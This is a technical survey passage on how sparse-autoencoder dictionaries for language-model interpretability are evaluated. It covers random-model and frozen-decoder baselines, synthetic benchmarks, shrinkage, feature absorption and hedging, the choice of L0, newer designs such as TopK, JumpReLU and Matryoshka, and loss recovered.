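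A trivial latent can get a perfect score without revealing anything about what the model computed from the text. If a latent is active only on the word "small", the label "the word 'small'" will be accurate and the judge will make no mistakes, but the latent only shows that the word was in the text.

Labels that are much too broad can also score well, because random passages are easy to reject. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "insulin" and its label is "medical terms". The judge will be right about all 50 active passages. If one of the 50 random passages is about medicine, the judge will get that one wrong and the score will be 0.99.

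For a polysemantic latent, the score depends on which of its active passages are tested. A latent like the earlier neuron whose top examples were all Korean will get the label "Korean text". If the active test passages are its strongest ones, the score is 1. If they cover the whole range of activation strengths and only 20 of the 50 are Korean, the judge correctly classifies those 20 and all 50 inactive passages, for a score of 0.70. That is well above guessing, although the label is wrong for most of the passages that activate the latent.

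### Models with random weights

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so it shows what scores to expect from the text and the architecture alone. Bricken and colleagues ran this control in 2023 by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and training an autoencoder on its activations. Many of the autoencoder's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text has alone.

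Their automated scores did not show this difference. In an appendix, they report that the median latent from the shuffled model scored higher than the median latent from the trained one. The shuffled model's single-token latents were very easy to predict, and the rest scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The trained model had fewer single-token latents. The test based on the model's output did separate the two models. For the shuffled model, Claude's guesses about the next token were no better than chance.

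Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on larger models. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with two versions whose weights they had redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix. Only one of these two versions kept the trained token embeddings. They also ran the trained model on noise, using a new random vector as the embedding every time a token appeared.

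Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and was used to run the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the noise were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random version scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. The autoencoders also reconstructed the random models' activations much better than they reconstructed the noise.

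Heap and colleagues write that the automated scores in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper separated random from trained one-layer models, but that paper's appendix reports that they did not. The two studies therefore agree about the score. They reach different conclusions because Bricken and colleagues also read the latents and examined their effects on the output, whereas Heap and colleagues set out to test the averages that researchers usually report. Their study also had a different setting, the residual stream, where each layer adds to the token's embedding and a random network has not been trained to remove it.

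A random network can have readable latents because the text is already sparse. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few feature directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ with strengths $z_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$, even a random one, gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{a}_i).$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths have not, so just as few of them are above zero. An autoencoder that finds the new directions will therefore have latents that respond to the same words as before. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but they may also help. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that passing inputs through a random MLP made them easier to describe sparsely, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more in a transformer.

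Labels can also make such latents sound more sophisticated than they are. One latent from a randomised model responds to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

To measure the difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

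$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. It was high in the noise control, but the labels there had no predictive value. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high scores.

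The last result partly preserves the claim about readable latents, because it suggests that a latent reflects something the model learned if it has a good label and activates on a wide variety of tokens. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, though, and Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is one such latent, because there is no reason to expect a random network to represent the bridge's English, Chinese and Greek names with a shared direction. A high average score for a whole dictionary does not show how many of its latents reflect something the model learned.

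The problem may also be worse for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. A rare word is a sparse input that already has meaning, whereas a knight fork is a relation between several pieces that a network has to compute before an autoencoder can find it.

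### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder to make three baselines. In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder weights stay random while the thresholds and the decoder learn. The main experiments used dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where each activation has 2,304 numbers.

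They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test classifies texts with the single best latent. The editing test, from a benchmark called RAVEL, replaces latent values that the autoencoder computed for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at leaving the others alone.

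No single baseline achieves all three results. The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the fully frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on editing. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores only 0.66 on probing. The interpretability figure also seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.88 in the more detailed results. The fully frozen decoder's probing score also depends on starting directions that the researchers drew to have the same covariance as Gemma's real activations, so they were not random in every respect.

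The table shows how the scores of a BatchTopK autoencoder with 160 active latents change as the constraint on the decoder tightens. All directions start from uniformly random values.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the random start | Length left free | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 (soft-frozen) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
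| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Fully freezing the decoder therefore makes reconstruction much less accurate. Even with the better starting directions, the frozen decoder explains only 57% of the variance, or 58% with a JumpReLU autoencoder, compared with 85% after full training.

The argument from the soft-frozen decoder depends on how random its directions really are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions being within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. They infer that the autoencoder must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. But a direction that has to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start $\mathbf{r}$ can still be

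$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Its length is 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If a feature lies along $\mathbf{u}$, the latent's direction reaches a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large amount of learning. The calculation rules out an exact match with the feature, but not a strong resemblance.

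The table supports this objection for editing and reconstruction, which both get worse as the free part shrinks, but not for probing, where a dictionary of completely random directions does as well as the soft-frozen one. A good probing result with a single latent is therefore very weak evidence that training found the right directions.

Editing is also a less demanding test than its scores suggest, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail to change the chosen fact but leave all the others intact. The fully frozen decoder is therefore only slightly better than no edit at all. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoders score 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are all so close to that of no edit that their similarity can't show much about any of the autoencoders or baselines.

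Freezing the decoder may randomise the wrong half of the autoencoder for testing interpretability. The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder trains freely, so it can learn to respond to a recognisable topic even if the latent's decoder direction is poor. The frozen encoder is the better control here, and it does much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Still, the decoder baselines show that a readable latent can have a largely random direction, which matters to anyone who plans to steer a model by adding that direction to its activations.

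The word "match" also overstates the results. Across three places in two models, with three training runs each, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same baselines and report the gap on each measure.

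### Features that are known in advance

Researchers can use artificial data to check directly whether an autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct number of active latents.

In one version of the test, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all common ones. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder that recovered only those would still capture many of the features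 present in a typical activation.

In the other version, every feature was equally common, so differences in frequency can't explain why features were missed. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none, but explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

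The test is severe, however. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap with a typical cosine of 0.1, so with 20 features present at strength 1, an absent feature picks up interference of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. That is enough to give about 40 absent features a reading of 1 or more, twice the number of features really present. If Gemma's layer had 73,728 features in random directions and 160 of them were present at equal strength, the same calculation would give about five such absent features. TopK's success shows that the directions can be found even under this much interference, but a method that fails this test may still work in a real model.

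Heap and colleagues tested the plain L1 autoencoder, which was not among the four designs, on an easier problem with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features present at a time. It recovered the features' directions almost perfectly, as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a more realistic test. Its artificial model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Some features can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some tend to occur together. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably also too small for all of a model's features. The researchers trained five designs, including the L1 autoencoder.

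They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained on the same activations with correct labels, averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method can detect these features almost perfectly. Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the autoencoders' lower score.

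Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the design that explained the most variance was poor at recovering features, while the one that recovered them best had poor reconstructions. When the researchers made features occur together more often, the variance explained rose but the F1 scores fell slightly. This fits the earlier example in which a single latent for legal contracts replaced two features. The L1 autoencoder did best of all at matching the true directions when feature strengths varied widely.

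Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on such favourable data is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark does not show that a design will work on a language model, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and real models may contain structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

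### How far to trust the benchmarks

Most comparisons between autoencoders use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its measures. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the score varied by chance, tracked the scores during training, and, where possible, compared the scores with the true answers in SynthSAEBench.

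Two of the measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are removed. Chanin built a perfect dictionary, whose latents were exactly the true features, and it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary autoencoders on this test. The other measure, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few latents damages the classifier for one category without damaging those for related categories. At its standard setting, its scores had no correlation with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true directions. When larger numbers of latents were removed, autoencoders scored worse on both measures the longer they were trained.

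Sparse probing scores correlated with the recovery of true directions, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the dictionaries could be expected to contain. But the scores stop distinguishing good dictionaries from better ones quite early. With 16 latents, almost all trained autoencoders classified single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable version used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, while SAEBench's original version has only five datasets.

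These results change how to read the comparison with frozen decoders, which used the original version of the test. Chanin estimates that, with one latent, the scores of two single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so the test may be too noisy to detect an advantage. With five latents the required difference is only 0.012, and Korznikov and colleagues found scores of 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.80 for the best baseline. Training therefore seems to improve the dictionary, but by less than one would expect if random directions were useless.

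Small improvements in design are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four close variants of one design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. When a researcher trains each variant only once and reports the best, its lead is often due to chance.

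The automated interpretability score is quite repeatable. On the autoencoder that Chanin tested, it averaged 0.84, and a difference of 0.016 between two runs would be reliable. But he could not check whether the score rises with the recovery of true features, because artificial features have no text for a language model to read. One method that Paulo and colleagues introduced, the intervention score, does not rely on text alone. It measures how well a person or a model could interpret the *effects* of changing a latent, and it accounts for some latents that the usual methods fail to explain.

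## What the L1 penalty distorts, and whether other methods repair it

A sparse autoencoder may miss a model's features because of the L1 penalty in particular, or because of any pressure to describe an activation with few latents. A different way of enforcing sparsity should help in the first case, but not in the second. The evidence suggests that the L1 penalty causes one of the known distortions, and that the rest come mostly from sparsity itself or from the limited size of the dictionary.

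### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes the values of active latents too small. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one latent's direction, which has length 1, at strength $x$. If the latent takes the value $f$, the loss is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

Its slope is zero when $-2(x - f) + \lambda = 0$, so the best value is

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent's value is 2.5, although a value of 3 would reproduce the activation exactly. The penalty lowers strong and weak activations by the same amount, so a feature at strength 3 loses a sixth of its value and one at strength 1 loses half. If $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero.

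Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that L1 autoencoders' reconstructions fell further short as $\lambda$ increased. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, however much compute they used. They tried a penalty based on tanh, which levels off as activations grow. It improved their numerical measures but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they did not understand.

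Shrinkage alone does little to change a latent's meaning, because subtracting a constant from its activations keeps the strongest examples in the same order and sets only the weakest to zero. But the penalty also seems to worsen the latents' directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap between the L1 autoencoder and their own design. They attribute the rest of the gap to their design's better directions.

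### Merging and absorption

The L1 penalty also favours merging features that occur together, as in the example of legal contracts, because the penalty is lower with one combined latent than with two separate ones. For two features at right angles, each of strength 1 and always present together, merging lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the incentive to merge latents. A penalty on the *number* of active latents would favour the merger even more, because the number falls from 2 to 1. A fixed limit on active latents, with no penalty, creates a similar incentive, because merging two latents frees a place for a third.

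Merging two features does little harm if they always occur together. Hierarchies are more troublesome. In a hierarchy, the broad feature often occurs without the narrow one, but the narrow one never occurs without the broad one. For example, "short" is one of many words that start with S. An autoencoder can keep a latent for "starts with S", turn it off on "short", and add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short". The reconstruction is still exact, with one active latent instead of two. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

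Absorption is a special case of the ambiguity that Peng and colleagues described for "music" and "jazz". If both strengths are 1 and $\lambda$ in their equation is −1, the parent's coefficient becomes zero and the child's direction becomes the sum of the two directions. The parent latent is then inactive whenever the child is present, so absorption changes when the parent is active as well as the child's direction.

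Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data, with four features at right angles and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower feature was present, and the narrower latent's direction became a mixture of both features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

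They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, using a task with known answers. They gave the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained logistic regression probes to predict the first letter from these activations. For each letter, they compared the probe with the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. They did this for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none performed as well as the probes.

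One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for words starting with S. It responded to most such words, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe for S classified it correctly. A different latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

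Ablating the "short" latent lowered the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first subtracted the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, which showed that the latent's component along that direction affected the model's answer.

The first of these two latents is active on words that start with S, and the second on forms of "short". Both have good specificity, so someone reading only the texts that activate them would find nothing wrong. The failure appears only in texts where the first latent is inactive, and its label doesn't show which S words it misses.

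The second latent activates on only one word, but its decoder direction represents both that word and its first letter. A latent can therefore be monosemantic in what activates it and still add several features to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, TopK autoencoders for the Llama model, and the JumpReLU autoencoders of Gemma Scope. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, which may help explain why Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. The measured rates are probably too low, because a case counts only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The measurements also stop at layer 17, because after that layer the model has already moved the spelling information to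 another token.

### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Absorption can occur only when the autoencoder has a latent for each of the two features. If it has room for only one, it tends to mix some of the other feature into that latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute this mixing to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

A dictionary with a single latent is enough to show why. Let the broad feature have direction (1, 0) and the narrow one (0, 1). Suppose the broad feature is present alone in 30% of activations and together with the narrow one in 10%, always at strength 1. A latent along (1, 0) reconstructs the first group exactly and misses the narrow feature in the second, so the average squared error is 0.1. If the same weights serve as encoder and decoder and there are no biases, turning the latent by an angle $\theta$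 towards the narrow feature changes the error to

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. The mixed latent reconstructs better than the correct one, even though it is slightly wrong on every activation.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case, because the mixed latent is active no more often than the correct one. It can help when two features are only loosely correlated, because a latent that mixes them would be active more often. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent this either.

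To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, their directions should move more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The old latents moved this way at every autoencoder size tested, from 128 latents to 65,536, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 and below.

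In one example, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use for such links. That latent had evidently been representing part of the style-sheet feature, which previously had no latent of its own.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so no size avoids both. BatchTopK autoencoders, a newer design, also showed more hedging than L1 autoencoders, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing loosely correlated features.

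### Choosing the number of active latents

Researchers also choose L0, the average number of active latents. They often plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat any point on the curve as acceptable as long as the code is sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that setting it lower makes latents polysemantic.

One experiment used artificial activations built from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, it learned some mixed latents but still got many right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong.

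The incorrect dictionary also reconstructed the input better. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same limit. When only five latents can be active but 11 features are present, each latent reduces the error more if it also carries part of the features that usually occur with its own. Comparing designs by reconstruction error at a low L0 would therefore rank a perfect dictionary below an incorrect one.

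Training can move an autoencoder away from the true feature directions even when it starts there. This happened in a smaller test with five features, of which two were present on average, when the researchers set L0 to 1.8. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Starting with too many active latents and reducing the number during training worked well, but starting with too few left lasting errors.

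Negative correlations may do the most damage in language, because most topics are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such a latent could have a sensible label while its direction adds unrelated noise to the reconstruction.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. One proposed guide is the similarity between decoder directions, which increases when latents share parts of the same features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes using a few latents did best at roughly the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. On this evidence, most dictionaries that researchers use are too sparse.

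The figure of 200 is not a general rule, however. In the first-letter experiment, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest single latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the later half. At a higher L0, the latents responded to more of the right words but also to more wrong ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others, and they recommend their measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

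### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The main alternatives to the plain L1 autoencoder separate whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. ReLU links the two. Suppose an encoder computes 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 for three latents, and the 0.4 is only interference from other features. Lowering all three biases by 0.4 sets the third latent to zero, but also reduces the others to 2.6 and 0.8. Setting every value below 0.5 to zero would remove the interference and leave the others at 3.0 and 1.2.

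A Gated autoencoder selects the active latents in one part of the encoder, the gate, and applies the L1 penalty only there. A second part, which shares the gate's directions but has its own scales and biases, estimates their strengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this design removed shrinkage and typically needed half as many active latents as a standard autoencoder for a similar reconstruction.

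TopK fixes the number of active latents for each token, so researchers can choose L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to adjust the penalty by trial and error to get the L0 they want. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), an autoencoder with a penalty of 0.1 had about 7 active latents per token, while one with a penalty of 0.01 had about 151. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

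JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. If $z_i$ is the value that the encoder computes before applying the threshold, then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the penalty is proportional to the number of active latents. To train the thresholds without an ordinary gradient, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, estimate how the *average* loss would change if a threshold moved slightly, using the activations that fall close to it.

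*AbsTopK* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect ReLU autoencoders to behave differently from TopK and JumpReLU ones. It shows that each activation function corresponds to one step of an algorithm for finding sparse codes. ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty whose weight approaches zero, whereas TopK and JumpReLU correspond to a real penalty on the number of active latents.

Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption. They are trained to reconstruct the activation using only the first latents in the dictionary, say the first 128, then the first 512, and so on up to the full set. If a latent for "starts with S" in the first group switches off on "short", that group's reconstruction gets worse, because the latent for "short" is probably in a later group and can't make up for it. Researchers can combine this training with any of the other methods, including the L1 penalty.

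| Design | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Shrinkage | An L1 penalty on the gate, and 50% more computation per training step |
| TopK | Shrinkage and the tuning of $\lambda$ | The same number of active latents on every token |
| BatchTopK | Shrinkage and the fixed number per token | An average set in advance, and more hedging than with L1 |
| JumpReLU | Shrinkage | More latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than in Gated autoencoders |
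| Matryoshka | Much of the absorption | More hedging, because the first groups are small dictionaries |

Latents that activate very often in JumpReLU autoencoders tend to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in the dictionaries that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, but they appear in the descriptions of many texts.

Chanin and colleagues propose weighting the groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder so that hedging and absorption partly cancel out. Hedging adds some of the narrow feature to the broad latent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts some. In an artificial example, giving the first group a quarter of the usual weight produced a nearly perfect dictionary. A milder adjustment improved several benchmark scores on Gemma 2 2B, but they do not expect one set of group weights to suit every feature.

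Researchers also still have to decide how many latents each input needs. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, point out that a picture of an eagle in flight needs fewer concepts than one of a happy man in sunglasses showing his lobsters. BatchTopK lets the number vary, but in their view mostly as a by-product of activation strength. They add a small network that predicts the number for each input, though a researcher still has to set the average.

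### How the newer designs compare with L1

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large comparison, of TopK and ReLU autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and models of the GPT-4 family. TopK gave better reconstructions at the same L0, and its lead grew with dictionary size. The largest TopK autoencoder, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, had only 7% dead latents, compared with 65% in the largest L1 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. But much of the reduction in dead latents came from better encoder initialisation and an extra loss term for reviving dead latents, rather than from TopK itself.

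Gao and colleagues also tested whether TopK latents were easier to explain than ReLU latents. For each latent, a program used up to 16 examples of the latent's activity to build an explanation from short token patterns with wildcards. The explanations for TopK latents covered more than 1.5 times as much of the latents' other activity as those for ReLU latents, and were only slightly less precise. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer stray activations, since TopK sets small values to zero. However, the test favours latents that respond to fixed phrases and reveals little about abstract ones.

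When people judged the latents, the differences were small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters assess 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B, half from Gated autoencoders and half from L1 autoencoders, without knowing which were which. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable to L1 latents.

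In the JumpReLU study, five raters assessed 405 latents from Gemma 2 9B and found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents about equally monosemantic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not include a plain L1 autoencoder, so any comparison with L1 depends on the earlier, rather uncertain result for Gated autoencoders. Both studies showed raters only texts that activated a latent. Those texts look perfectly consistent even when absorption occurs, so a design could suffer badly from absorption and still get good ratings.

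*SAEBench* (2025) compared the designs on eight measures. All the newer designs did better than the ReLU autoencoders on absorption, on editing facts, and on two tests of removing selected information. The ReLU autoencoders did best on one measure. Chanin later found that the two removal tests were unreliable at their standard settings, so absorption and editing are the better evidence against L1. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200, but their reconstructions were worse than TopK's and BatchTopK's.

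Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was also the best design for recovering the known features in their artificial data. They suspect that its weaker results at low L0 come from dead latents, not the design itself. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well.

Some other evidence favours L1. Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 autoencoders agreed more across random seeds than JumpReLU or TopK autoencoders did, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant advantage for newer designs in their probing experiments. The newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately and avoid shrinkage. But only Matryoshka training directly targets absorption, and no comparison so far shows that any of these designs makes latents much more monosemantic than the L1 penalty does.

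### The L1 penalty in 2026

Researchers still train L1 autoencoders, but mostly for comparison. Ghosh and colleagues included them among four designs for Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares them with TopK and JumpReLU at similar values of L0. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines all 252 autoencoders released with SAEBench, 36 of which are standard ReLU autoencoders. *Mind the Tail* trains its L1 autoencoders with the Matryoshka objective, so their loss differs from the one used in 2023.

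Researchers who need a dictionary to study a model usually choose a design other than the L1-penalised autoencoder, and the main public collections also use other designs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage. Results from 2023 and 2024 about L1 latents therefore don't automatically apply to the dictionaries now in use. These have different strengths, but many of the same faults related to absorption and low L0.

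## How much of the model's computation passes through the latents

Researchers can test whether a language model uses a dictionary's latents by changing the model's activations as it runs. Substitution replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Ablation sets a single latent to zero to test its effect. Unlike clamping a latent far above its usual maximum, both methods keep the model close to its normal range, because each latent either keeps a value it has on ordinary text or drops to zero, its value on most tokens.

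### Replacing activations with their copies

The usual measure for substitution is the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the language model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the whole activation is set to zero. Suppose the three losses are 3.00, 3.21 and 4.00. Zeroing the activation raises the loss by 1.00 and using the reconstruction raises it by only 0.21, so the reconstruction recovers 79% of the loss that zeroing adds.

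Bricken and colleagues measured 79% for their dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% for their dictionary of 131,072. They also point out that a researcher can raise the figure by weakening the L1 penalty, which lets more latents be active at once.

They warn readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point will need more latents than the one before, and 94.5% may be much further from a full account than it sounds. The measure also counts everything that passes through the dictionary, whether or not the latents carrying it are interpretable. They still think the 79% reflects something real, because ablating individual latents changed the model's predictions as the interpretations of those latents implied.

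A stricter test would replace each latent's true value with the value that its written label predicts. The loss recovered would then count only what the labels explain. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 latents and a single passage of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues ran a cheaper version on GPT-2 small, using explanations built from short token patterns instead of written labels. The simulated latents explained more of the model than a weak baseline, a table of which token tends to follow which. But short patterns can't express most abstract concepts, so more expressive explanations might do much better.

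### Why 98% can be a poor score

The loss recovered also depends on how much zeroing the activation raises the loss. In a one-layer model, zeroing the MLP activation leaves the attention block's output in place. Zeroing the residual stream of a deep model removes everything the model has computed up to that layer, so the loss becomes very large. If zeroing raises the loss from 2 to 12, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%, and one that raises it to 3 still scores 90%.

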